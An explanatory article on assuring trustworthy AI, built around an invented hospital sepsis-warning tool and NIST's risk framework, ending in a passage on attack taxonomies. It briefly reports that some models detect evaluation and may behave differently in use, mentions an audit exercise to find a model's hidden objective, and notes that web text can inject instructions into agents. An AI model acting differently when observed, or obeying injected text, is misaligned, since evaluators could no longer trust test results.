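# Assuring the trustworthiness of AI systems across several dimensions, before and after deployment

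## What it means to assure that an AI system is trustworthy

Assurance means using evidence and argument to give other people justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements. Engineers have done this for decades with aircraft, medical devices and railway signals. For artificial intelligence (AI), the requirements are usually grouped under trustworthiness, which official frameworks divide into dimensions such as reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards and measurement agency, lists seven "characteristics" of trustworthy AI in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) of January 2023. NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, SI RMF 2.0, on December 9; "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US administration's name for all AI.

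### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, a readiness to depend on someone or something. Trustworthiness is a property of the person or thing trusted, and it can warrant that attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trust as justified when it is rational, for instance because it rests on good evidence, and as well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. A nurse who has read a careful but mistaken test report may have justified trust in a faulty machine.

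Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI systems. On their view, betrayal requires trust, and software that fails only disappoints its users, so they would say that hospital staff rely on their software and trust the people who built it. Writers on AI mostly use the word more loosely. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026), for example, treats trust as a human disposition to rely on an AI system in a given context, and trustworthiness as the properties that justify that reliance. Assurance is possible under either usage, because in both, confidence must be justified by facts about the system and the people behind it.

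Assurance should therefore aim for well-placed trust rather than more trust. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill cited investors who wrongly trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions and parents who wrongly distrusted the measles vaccine and refused it for their children. She concluded that audit deserves to be associated with trust only where it helps people tell the trustworthy from the untrustworthy. By that standard, an assurance effort that leads a hospital to reject a bad product has succeeded.

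Research on AI often measures users' trust in a system but reports the result as the system's trustworthiness. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found this confusion across the field. Questionnaires capture what users think of a system, and accuracy figures describe the system itself, but the relation between the two remains poorly understood. Thirty-four of the papers contained no explicit verification or validation, and the most common method among the other nine was a survey. The sample covers academic papers that discuss trustworthiness, so it provides little evidence about how companies test their products.

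### From a broad word to a requirement

Nobody can check whether a system is trustworthy in general. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) builds on a proposal to treat trustworthiness as the ability to fulfil explicit commitments, or "contracts", made in advance for a particular context. In engineering terms, these commitments are requirements, which state what a system must do or be precisely enough to check.

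In an invented example, a hospital buys a tool that reads patients' electronic records and warns of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Every 15 minutes, the software collects each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results. A model, a mathematical function fitted to the records of past patients, turns these data into a risk score. When the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen, the software alerts the responsible nurse, who examines the patient and decides whether to call a doctor.

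An AI system includes the model, the data, the software around the model, the settings, any tools it can use and the people who work with it. If the nurse's phone is on mute, the system fails even though the model works correctly. A requirement therefore has to name the right object, whether that is the model or the whole system. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on the testing and evaluation of AI, describes an organisation that checks the security of its model and believes it has checked the whole system. The findings would leave out the infrastructure, where an attacker may well get in.

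For the sepsis tool, the hospital might set these four requirements, one on each of four dimensions:

- **Reliability.** In every three-month period, the tool warns of at least 80 of every 100 sepsis cases before staff have begun treatment, with at most four false warnings for each correct one.
- **Safety.** If the tool stops receiving data, staff learn of it within ten minutes, so that nobody takes the absence of warnings for an all-clear.
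- **Privacy.** Only the staff who treat a patient can see that patient's data through the tool.
- **Fairness.** The share of sepsis cases that the tool catches in time differs by no more than five percentage points between women and men.

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the part of the AI RMF that deals with these dimensions, leaves both the metrics and thresholds such as these to human judgment. The figure of "80 per cent" would be incomplete without the period in the first requirement, because reliability, in the international definition that NIST adopts, is the ability to perform as required for a given time and under given conditions.

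### Meeting the specification, failing the patient

Evidence is anything that bears on whether a system meets a requirement, such as a test result, an activity log, a design document or an expert's inspection. Verification uses objective evidence to establish that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation uses it to establish that the system is fit for a specific intended use. NIST groups both with testing and evaluation under the abbreviation TEVV. It uses evaluation as the general term and treats testing as one method among many, with a strictly specified and repeatable procedure.

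The two checks can give opposite results. Suppose the specification for the sepsis tool requires it to warn of at least 80 of every 100 cases before the diagnosis appears in the record, which is slightly less than the hospital needs. The developer runs the tool on the records of 1,000 past sepsis patients, and it warns of 840 in time, so verification succeeds. A doctor at the hospital then finds that in 600 of those 840 cases, a colleague had ordered antibiotics before the warning and entered the diagnosis hours later. The model had learned that an order for antibiotics is a sign of sepsis. The tool therefore gives nurses useful notice in only 240 of the 1,000 cases.

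The developer's test was correct, but the specification used a convenient timestamp instead of the moment that mattered, and only someone who knew the ward could notice. NIST likewise says that validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation's own requirements, while verification can be done without insight into the user. The verdict also depends on the use as well as the product, so the same tool might work well for counting the hospital's sepsis cases at the end of each month.

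An agent built on a language model carries out tasks in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database, and it may act differently when given the same task twice. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports growing recognition that systems whose outputs are sampled from a distribution do not fit the yes-or-no terms of classical safety engineering. This is true of single outputs, but a requirement can set a rate, as the one for the sepsis tool does, and a system either meets that rate or does not. Whether it does remains uncertain because the evidence comes from a limited number of trials. Some requirements cannot be tested even this way, because nobody has found a way to express them in measurable terms.

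A test result also needs an argument connecting it to the claim. Here the missing step was the assumption that a diagnosis enters the record before treatment starts. An assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim, sets out such steps so that others can challenge them. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) goes further and defines trustworthiness itself as "a validated and verified claim of responsible use of AI technology". This definition usefully demands evidence, but it confuses being trustworthy with having been shown to be trustworthy. A sound tool that nobody has examined would not count as trustworthy. The definition also makes it hard to describe the case that assurance most needs to guard against, a bad system whose paperwork is in order.

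### Who sees what

Five parties matter in the hospital example. The developer is the company that built the tool. The deployer is the hospital that puts it into use, and the users are the nurses and doctors who receive its warnings. The affected people are the patients, who bear the consequences and may never learn that the tool exists. An outside assessor, such as a regulator or a hired auditor, examines the system on behalf of others.

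No single party sees all the evidence. The company knows its training data, its failed experiments and the model's weak points, but it cannot observe how the model is used on a night shift. The hospital has the live records and knows which patients turned out to have sepsis. Nurses know which warnings they have learned to ignore. A patient may be the only person who knows that a symptom went unrecorded. NIST describes the same split along the AI supply chain, where developers know the model well but have little insight into its eventual use, while end users know how it is used but have little insight into the model.

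With general-purpose models the gap widens, because one company's model may be built into thousands of other companies' products. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three NIST workshops and 87 papers and found that information sharing between these companies is immature. A developer may not know how customers use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports it. The law can also limit sharing, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent. Whether outside assessors find a problem can depend on what they have access to. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

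Evidence also has to suit the person who receives it. O'Neill observed that many systems of accountability produce material that outsiders cannot use to decide whom to trust, and that simplified versions such as school league tables gain clarity by making doubtful assumptions. A patient with sepsis will not read a validation study, but she can reasonably ask whether someone competent and independent has read it and had the authority to reject the system.

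It is also unsettled who must act when something goes wrong. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which records views from a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as a topic for future work.

### After release

Suppose that the developer corrects the specification and retrains the model, which then passes every check. The hospital starts using the tool in March. By autumn, the hospital has opened a cancer ward, whose patients often have abnormal blood counts without sepsis. Nurses who have come to rely on the warnings measure temperatures less often, so the model receives less data. An update to the records software changes the unit of one laboratory value. The developer releases a new version of the model. Any of these changes can invalidate the earlier check results, although only the new version changes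 the model itself.

NIST therefore treats evaluation results as tied to the time of the test, more so for AI than for other technology, because the statistics a model relies on can shift and some systems keep learning during use. Rao and colleagues add that tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, which cannot reproduce the variety of real use. They also cite cases in which models detected that they were being evaluated, and such models may behave differently in normal use. This may be a problem for a language-model agent, but not for the sepsis tool, whose score depends on the numbers in the record. Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and deployers need to repeat testing, evaluation, verification and validation after deployment.

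Much of the work done after deployment is called monitoring, which Rao and colleagues define as any type of measurement, continuous or not, once a system is in at least partial working use. Verification in use is narrower and more demanding. It means showing with objective evidence that a stated requirement still holds for the system as people now use it. The NIST framework conflates the two when it describes "ongoing testing or monitoring that confirms a system is performing as intended", since measurement alone seldom confirms this.

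Monitoring might show that the sepsis tool sent 40 warnings a day in March and 25 a day in June. The drop is a useful signal, but it could equally come from fewer infections in summer, a broken data feed, or a model that has begun to miss cases. To verify the reliability requirement, the hospital has to know which patients had sepsis, including those for whom the tool sent no warning, when their treatment began, and which version of the tool was running. It also needs enough cases. If doctors pick 50 of the quarter's several hundred confirmed cases at random and find that the tool caught 40 in time, the rate in the sample is 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 67 to 89 per cent, so the hospital cannot yet tell whether the tool meets its requirement.

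The safety requirement calls for a different procedure. A year of monitoring without a missed alert doesn't show whether the alert works if the data feed never failed. Someone has to cut the feed on purpose, with staff ready to monitor patients manually, and time how long the alert takes to arrive.

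## How NIST and other frameworks divide trustworthiness

The hospital in the example wrote requirements on reliability, safety, privacy and fairness. It could easily have forgotten something, such as what happens when an attacker gets into the records software. A framework makes such omissions less likely by providing a list that many people have already debated. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency held three workshops and took public comments on two drafts before it published the AI RMF with its seven characteristics. The European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the international standards bodies have their own lists, which partly overlap with NIST's.

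### The seven characteristics

NIST took several of its definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, a vocabulary of trustworthiness that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2022.

NIST's list begins with "valid and reliable". NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, the standard vocabulary for quality management, and its definition of reliability from TS 5723. It adds two component qualities, accuracy and robustness. Accuracy is the closeness of a result to the true value or the accepted one. For sepsis it has to be the accepted value, because no single laboratory test settles the diagnosis. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", which for NIST include uses that nobody planned for.

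The hospital's minimum of 80 timely warnings per 100 cases tests accuracy but hardly tests robustness. Suppose 400 patients develop sepsis in three months, 40 of them on the new cancer ward. The tool gives timely warnings for 312 of the 360 cases elsewhere and 10 of the 40 on the cancer ward. Its overall rate is 80.5 per cent, so it passes, although it misses three quarters of the cases on a ward where many patients have weak immune systems. NIST suggests reporting accuracy separately for different segments of the data, which would reveal the tool's poor performance on that ward.

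TS 5723 defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Someone has to define those conditions, and the hospital has thought of one, the loss of incoming data. It might add a surge of false warnings that draws nurses away from other patients, or the arrival of a newborn, whose normal pulse would be alarming in an adult. A tool fitted to adult records should give no score for a newborn, because a low score could falsely reassure staff.

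For "secure and resilient", NIST adapted the definition of resilience from TS 5723 and described security in its own words. A resilient system withstands unexpected events and changes, or at least degrades "safely and gracefully". Security includes resilience and adds protection against attack, so that data and functions stay confidential, intact and available. The security concerns NIST lists include adversarial examples (inputs crafted to mislead a model), data poisoning (tampering with the training data) and the theft of models or data. A hospital probably has more to fear from ordinary ransomware. It could require that the tool resume within an hour of the records software coming back and then rescore every patient. A language-model agent that reads web pages is more exposed to attack, because anyone who can add text to a page can try to give it instructions.

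"Accountable and transparent" has no definition from an international standard. NIST describes transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, whether or not they realise they are doing so. It doesn't define accountability, stating only that accountability presupposes transparency and that the relation between risk and accountability differs between cultures, legal systems and sectors. For the sepsis tool, the hospital could require a log of every score with the model version and threshold in use. It could also require the name of the person who chose that threshold, and a way for patients to learn that the tool was used in their care and to seek redress.

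NIST separates explainability from interpretability. An explanation describes how a system works, while an interpretation conveys what an output means given the system's purpose. If the tool gives a patient a score of 0.7, for example, an explanation shows the nurse that a fast pulse and low blood pressure raised the score. An interpretation tells her that about one in five patients with such a score turns out to have sepsis. Explanations would also have exposed the flaw that made the tool's first version fail. If they had listed an order for antibiotics as the main reason for most of the warnings, a doctor would soon have noticed that the model was following the staff's own suspicions.

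For privacy, NIST draws on its 2020 Privacy Framework, which refers to norms and practices that help to safeguard human autonomy, identity and dignity. These cover freedom from intrusion, limits on observation and people's control over information about themselves. The hospital's rule on who may see a patient's data protects confidentiality, which is only part of privacy. Patients whose records helped to train the model may never have agreed to that use, and AI can infer private facts from data that look harmless. The hospital might therefore add a rule on whether the developer may use hospital records to retrain the model.

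The full name of the last characteristic is "fair – with harmful bias managed". NIST offers a description instead of a strict definition, on the ground that perceptions of fairness differ among cultures and applications. It distinguishes three sources of bias, none of which requires prejudice:

- **Systemic bias** lies in institutions and society. Doctors may have ordered fewer tests for poorer patients, so that their records contain fewer signs of illness.
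- **Computational and statistical bias** often comes from unrepresentative samples, for example a training set with very few pregnant women.
- **Human-cognitive bias** lies in how people read an output. A nurse may take a warning about a 25-year-old less seriously than one about a 75-year-old.

Testing against the hospital's limit of a five-percentage-point difference between women and men would reveal little of this. NIST cautions that a system with balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be unfair, for instance because people with disabilities cannot use it.

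The definitions become looser further down the list. NIST draws on international standards to define "validation", "reliability", "safety" and "resilience", but relies on its own publications or plain description for the later characteristics. The later characteristics are harder to assure because requirements based on vague terms are also vague.

### The base, the vertical box and the weakest link

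In NIST's diagram, "valid and reliable" forms the base under the other characteristics, because NIST regards it as a necessary condition of trustworthiness. For example, a tool that warned of sepsis at random would be worthless, even though it would catch the same share of cases among women and men, need no patient data and be easy to explain.

NIST draws "accountable and transparent" as a vertical box beside the other qualities because it relates to all of them. NIST acknowledges that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair. However, it is difficult to find out whether an opaque system has the other qualities, especially as the system changes over time. Patients may value transparency for its own sake, and assessors need it to get evidence about everything else.

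NIST also writes that trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics". This makes more sense as a rule that each characteristic that matters for a given use must meet its own minimum, so that excellent privacy does not make up for missed cases, than as a literal ranking. To rank the characteristics, the hospital would have to decide whether a six-point gap between women and men is weaker than an alert that takes 12 minutes to arrive, and percentages and minutes have no common scale. NIST qualifies its statement by adding that all seven characteristics rarely apply in one setting, that some matter more than others, and that improving one can come at the expense of another.

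### Four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage

While the characteristics describe a system, the second part of the AI RMF describes the work of the organisations that build, buy or use it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups this work under four functions, which it divides into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Most subcategories are a sentence or two long and describe an outcome, such as a policy being in place or a risk being documented.

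Govern covers policies, roles and culture, and it applies throughout the other three functions. The board would make a named manager responsible for the sepsis tool, decide how much risk to accept, keep an inventory of the hospital's AI systems and plan how to retire the tool.

In Map, the hospital establishes the tool's context by working out who will use it and on which patients, which components come from other companies, and what could go wrong. By the end, it should know enough to make an initial decision on whether to proceed. Talking to ward doctors at this stage could have saved the developer's first version.

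In the Measure function, an organisation chooses metrics and applies them, starting with the most significant risks. NIST wants it to document any risk or characteristic that it will not or cannot measure. This is sensible, because an assessor who sees no figure for privacy needs to know whether the hospital found no problem or never checked.

Under Manage, the organisation acts on what it has found. It can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a risk, and it needs a way to switch off a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the Playbook of voluntary suggestions that accompanies the AI RMF, begins by noting that AI may not be the right solution for the task. The framework also lists non-AI alternatives as something to consider. For the hospital, one alternative would be a paper chart on which nurses add up points for abnormal pulse, temperature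 and breathing.

An organisation may pick the subcategories that suit its needs and resources. NIST stresses that they are not a checklist and need not be followed in order, although it expects most organisations to start with Map once the governance structure exists. A clinic with two administrators can therefore use the framework, but an outsider learns very little from being told only that an organisation follows it.

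### Where the characteristics meet the measurements

The second category of Measure links the two parts of the framework. Seven of its 13 subcategories correspond to the seven characteristics, in the order NIST defines them. The table below adds examples from NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook chapter on this function.

| Characteristic | Subcategory | Examples of measurements in the Playbook |
|---|---|---|
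| Valid and reliable | Measure 2.5 | Confidence intervals; checks that a test measures the concept it claims to measure |
| Safe | Measure 2.6 | Performance under stress; response times and downtime in incidents |
| Secure and resilient | Measure 2.7 | Red-team exercises (deliberate attacks by testers); the time testers need to bypass a defence |
| Accountable and transparent | Measure 2.8 | Number of times users override the system; complaints and the time to respond to them |
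| Explainable and interpretable | Measure 2.9 | Fidelity of explanations to the model; tests of explanations with end users |
| Privacy-enhanced | Measure 2.10 | *k*-anonymity (each person's record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others on identifying details) |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Measure 2.11 | Differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates |
| None | Measure 2.12 | Energy and water consumption; greenhouse gas emissions |

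The developer of the sepsis tool neglected the check on concepts in the first row. The Playbook warns about proxies, indicators that stand in for something a team cannot observe directly. "Warned before the diagnosis entered the record" was a proxy for "warned in time to help", and nobody had shown that the two coincide.

Measure 2.5 and 2.6 require the organisation to demonstrate that the system is valid, reliable and safe, with a remaining risk no greater than it has decided to tolerate. Measure 2.7, 2.8, 2.10 and 2.11 only require it to evaluate or examine the matter and document the findings. A hospital that found and documented a 30-point gap between women and men would satisfy the letter of Measure 2.11. The Playbook also suggests defining acceptable differences between groups and deciding in advance what to do if a gap exceeds them. The Manage function then covers the response. But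 the Playbook's suggestions are optional, so a reader of a fairness report should check whether it sets a limit on the gap as well as reporting its size.

Environmental impact has its own subcategory, Measure 2.12, although it is not one of the seven characteristics. Under this measure, NIST asks organisations to assess the environmental impact of training and managing models, and the Playbook suggests setting acceptable levels of resource consumption and estimating emissions with carbon calculators. The definition of safety also mentions the environment, but it concerns systems that endanger their surroundings, such as a faulty controller in a chemical plant. A hospital that works only from the list of characteristics may therefore overlook how much electricity a system uses. Electricity use is unlikely to change the hospital's decision about a small model that scores vital signs, but it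 could matter more for a large language model.

The other five subcategories concern the quality of the evidence. Three cover the documentation of test sets and tools, the protection and representativeness of human subjects, and testing under conditions similar to real use. Under the fourth, Measure 2.13, the organisation examines whether its metrics and test procedures work. The fifth, Measure 2.4, applies once the system is running.

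### What NIST asks for after deployment

Under Measure 2.4, an organisation monitors how the system and its components function and behave in live use. NIST's reason is drift, in which the environment changes until the system no longer meets the assumptions of its original design. The suggested steps would look like this at the hospital.

1. Staff compare the figures from live use with the same figures from before deployment. If the tool sent warnings for 6 per cent of patients in testing and now does so for 3 per cent, somebody investigates.
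2. They test statistically whether the incoming data have changed, for example whether white blood cell counts are lower on average since the cancer ward opened.
3. They make sure that an alert goes off when such a change or an anomaly occurs.
4. They compare the tool's outputs with newly collected ground truth, the correct answers, as these become available. For sepsis this means confirmed diagnoses and the times at which treatment began.
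5. Trained reviewers look at unexpected data, and the hospital warns nurses when the scores may be unreliable.

Only the fourth step bears directly on whether the tool still catches 80 cases in 100.

Manage 4.1 calls for the organisation to put a monitoring plan into practice. The plan should include ways to collect and evaluate input from users, appeal against or override an output, respond to and recover from incidents, manage changes and decommission the system. If three nurses report in one week that warnings arrive after the doctor has come, the plan should determine who reads these reports and who can take the tool out of service. Without such a plan, nobody might have the authority to act on the data from Measure 2.4.

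NIST does not specify in either subcategory how many cases to check, how often to check them or how large a change should trigger action. Under Govern, each organisation sets the frequency of its own reviews. NIST leaves these choices open partly on principle and partly because knowledge is limited. In NIST's report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues describe best practices and validated methods as nascent.

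### The revision and the new name

NIST is now revising the framework, for political as well as technical reasons. The online edition notes that the White House AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The clearest target in version 1.0 is the third category of Govern, which calls for workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in managing AI risks. The consequences are less obvious for Measure 2.12, which covers environmental impact without mentioning climate change. They are also less obvious for the text on fairness, which refers to equity, though much of it concerns errors and skewed samples that engineers would want to find regardless of politics.

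The term "Super Intelligence" in the name of the successor, SI RMF 2.0, comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026. The White House presented the order together with an industry accord, and Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise cooperation with AI companies over regulation. The order directs federal agencies to use the new term for AI but leaves the legal definition unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) noted in *What's In A Name?*. In other fields the word usually means a machine far more capable than any human, but in the government's usage it also covers the hospital's sepsis tool. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified the day after the order, still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

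The draft of version 2.0 of the framework is open for public comment, and version 1.0 is still the only final edition. NIST intends to update the Playbook after revising the framework. The illustration with NIST's announcement shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, so the four functions remain, and a hospital that has organised its evidence by function can expect to keep that structure.

### How other frameworks divide the same ground

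Four other lists often come up alongside NIST's, and they are different kinds of document. In April 2019 the European Commission's 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted five principles the same year as recommendations to governments and to everyone who develops or operates AI, and revised them in 2024.

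The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Its Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and recruitment software. ISO/IEC 25059, published in 2023, is a quality model, a standard list of properties that engineers use to specify and evaluate a product. It extends an older model for ordinary software.

| Framework | Main headings | What it has that most others lack | What has no main heading |
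|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; fairness | Validity for a specific use as the base for everything else | Human oversight; societal and environmental wellbeing |
| EU expert group | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; accountability | Human agency: people's ability to make their own informed decisions | Validity; explainability (part of transparency) |
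| EU AI Act, Articles 9–15 | Risk management; data governance; technical documentation; record-keeping; transparency towards deployers; human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Duties to produce technical documentation and automatic logs | Fairness; privacy; environmental impact |
| OECD principles | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability | Shared economic benefit; the rule of law and democratic values | Validity; human oversight (part of the principle on human rights) |
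| ISO/IEC 25059 | Functional suitability; performance efficiency; compatibility; usability; reliability; security; maintainability; portability; and a separate set for quality in use | Maintainability; compatibility with other software | Fairness; privacy; accountability |

A framework may cover a subject without giving it a main heading. The AI Act has no article on fairness among these seven, but Article 10 requires developers to examine their data for possible biases, and the EU regulates privacy mainly through its data protection law. ISO/IEC 25059 has a property for reducing societal and ethical risks, one level below its main headings. NIST covers human oversight under Govern and Map, where organisations define roles and procedures for it.

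The placement still has consequences, and human oversight is the best example. NIST's framework treats it mostly as something an organisation arranges. Article 14 of the AI Act makes it a design requirement. The developer has to build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, disregard or override its output, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on a machine too much. ISO/IEC 25059 similarly includes "user controllability" and "intervenability", which concern whether people can step in soon enough. The hospital trains its nurses either way, but the developer has a part in oversight only if it is a property of the product. The developer then has to show, for example, that nurses who receive a wrong warning on the screen notice the error often enough.

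Societal wellbeing, as the EU expert group meant it, includes effects on work, social relationships, democracy and the environment. For the sepsis tool, one might ask whether young nurses who start their careers with it still learn to recognise sepsis on their own. A study could answer this, but it would take years and need wards without the tool for comparison, so one hospital can't settle the question before a purchase. Maintainability is a more mundane property that is missing from the ethical lists, and it determines whether the developer can correct the model quickly when someone finds a fault.

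European standards bodies are writing detailed standards to support the AI Act, at the European Commission's request. The subjects include risk management, data set quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. These standards will therefore determine much of what phrases such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" in Article 15 mean in practice. General standards that apply to both recruitment software and medical devices can hardly set one accuracy figure for both, so they are more likely to specify how developers measure accuracy and justify the level they choose.

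### Vague words and missing thresholds

A common objection to all these lists is that they are too vague to test against. NIST's example of a system requirement, in Map 1.6, is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users", and no tester could determine from that whether a product passes. The framework also sets no minimum accuracy and no maximum gap between groups. One hospital could tolerate a five-point gap between women and men and another a 20-point gap, and both could truthfully report that they had evaluated fairness under the AI RMF. On this view, the lists mainly supply respectable vocabulary that a company can adopt without changing its product.

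NIST replies that the right metrics and thresholds depend on the context, so people who know the context should choose them. The AI RMF is meant for every sector and use, so any single threshold it set would be too strict for some systems and far too lax for others. Four false warnings for each correct one may be acceptable in a system that predicts sepsis, since a nurse can check on a patient in a few minutes and a missed case can be fatal. The same ratio would be unacceptable for an agent that blocks customers' bank accounts on suspicion of fraud.

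This is a good answer to anyone who wants universal numbers, but it leaves open who chooses the threshold and when. A developer whose tool catches 78 per cent of cases has a reason to decide afterwards that 75 is enough. The AI RMF offers some protection against this. NIST's Playbook suggests that organisations define acceptable limits and document how they selected their metrics, and Measure 1.3 calls for assessments to involve people other than the system's front-line developers. However, those people may work for the same company, and nothing obliges the organisation to set its limits before the test or disclose them.

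The AI Act is stricter on this point, while still leaving room for context. It sets no accuracy figure either. But Article 9 requires a high-risk system to be tested against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the developer has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. Article 15 requires the developer to state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use. A hospital that uses the voluntary AI RMF can also set its threshold in advance. Before the test, it writes down the 80 per cent figure, the reasons for it and the name of the doctor who approved it. If the tool then reaches 78 per cent, the hospital may still buy it, but it has to lower its own published standard and explain why.

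## Measuring each dimension before release

The hospital has written down its 80 per cent requirement and the reasons for it, and now needs a test result to compare with that figure. Getting one involves several choices about how to measure reliability. The hospital first turns the requirement into a metric, a quantity it can compute, such as the share of sepsis cases in which the warning came before treatment. The threshold is the value the metric has to reach. The test result is the metric's value in a particular set of cases, with a margin of uncertainty.

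Each choice narrows the meaning of the original word. "Before treatment" might mean before a doctor orders antibiotics or before a nurse gives them. The two can be an hour apart, so a tool may pass under one definition and fail under the other.

The hospital tests the retrained model on the records of 500 of its own past sepsis patients and several thousand other patients. The table below shows fictitious results.

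| Dimension | Requirement | Metric | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The tool warns of sepsis before staff begin treatment | Share of cases with a timely warning; false warnings per correct one | At least 80%; at most 4 | 425 of 500 (85%); 3.5 |
| Security | Nobody with an ordinary staff login can change a score or suppress a warning | Successful attacks by hired testers in ten days | 0 | 1, through the laboratory interface |
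| Privacy | Outsiders cannot tell whose records trained the model | Share of training patients that a simulated attack identifies while wrongly naming 1% of other patients | At most 2% | 1.3% |
| Fairness | The tool catches sepsis about equally well in women and men | Difference in the share of timely warnings | At most 5 points | 3.2 points (183 of 220 women, 242 of 280 men) |

### Accuracy and calibration

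For 425 timely warnings in 500 cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 82 to 88 per cent, entirely above the 80 per cent threshold. The hospital should decide before the test whether the measured rate or the lower end of the interval has to reach the threshold. With 410 timely warnings, the measured rate would be 82 per cent and the lower end about 78, so the system would pass under the first rule and fail under the second.

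If nurses also see a risk figure, it has to be calibrated. Among patients given a 20 per cent risk, about 20 in 100 should have sepsis. A tester sorts patients into bands by predicted risk and compares the prediction in each band with the share who had sepsis. If 62 of the 200 patients in the 20 per cent band had it, the prediction was 11 percentage points too low. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a tool that gave every patient the hospital's average risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a nurse tell which patients were more likely to have sepsis.

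Neither measure can show that the warnings help patients. The records come from a time when no nurse received a warning, so they don't show how staff would respond to one. Good results on old records also often fail to carry over to live use.

### Hazards and rare failures

Evidence on safety usually starts with a hazard analysis. A team of nurses, doctors and engineers lists the states in which the tool could contribute to harm, works back to the possible causes and assigns a safeguard to each. For the loss of incoming data, the causes might include a network fault, an update that renames a data field, and a crashed server that leaves an old, reassuring score on the screen. The last is easy to miss, because an alert on the same server would crash with it. The quality of the list depends on the team's experience and imagination, and the team cannot measure how many hazards it has missed.

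Once the team has named a hazard, testers can measure how well the safeguard works. For instance, to check that the tool never scores a newborn, they feed it records from the maternity ward and count the scores it produces. If they see none, they still can't conclude that the failure rate is zero.

Let *p* be the true probability of a failure. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they do, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100 newborns without a failure, the hospital can claim a rate below about 3 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 newborns without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so 3,000 trials would no longer be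 enough.

Checking each group separately multiplies the number of cases needed. If ten clinics each record a baby's age differently, and the hospital wants the bound of 1 in 1,000 for every clinic, it needs to test about 30,000 newborns in total. Each of the ten bounds then has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. For 95 per cent confidence in all ten at once, a simple correction raises the total to about 53,000.

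The trials also have to be independent. The tool calculates a score every 15 minutes, so one baby who stays for a month accounts for almost 3,000 scores. But if the software has that baby's age right once, it will probably have it right every time, so statistically those scores are close to a single trial.

The number of situations worth testing for a language-model agent grows much faster than any testing budget. NIST's outline of a testing standard describes a "combinatorial explosion" of system elements and situations. An agent that handles invoices may encounter any combination of suppliers, currencies, file formats and instructions, in any order. If it completes 3,000 test tasks without a failure, the result supports an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its failure rate only for tasks like those in the sample.

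### Attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of its life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Against a predictive system such as the sepsis tool, an attacker may try to make it unavailable, corrupt its outputs or extract private information. For generative models, which produce text or images, the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the restrictions on what the model may produce.

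A tester can turn this into a plan. In an evasion attack on the sepsis tool, someone alters a patient's temperature reading just enough to keep the score below the threshold. In a poisoning attack, someone slips false records into the data for the next round of training. The plan also has to state what the testers know, because a report of "no successful attack" means little without this information. Testers running a "white-box" attack have the model's internal parameters and can calculate which small change lowers the score most, while those running a "black-box" attack can only submit inputs and observe the outputs.

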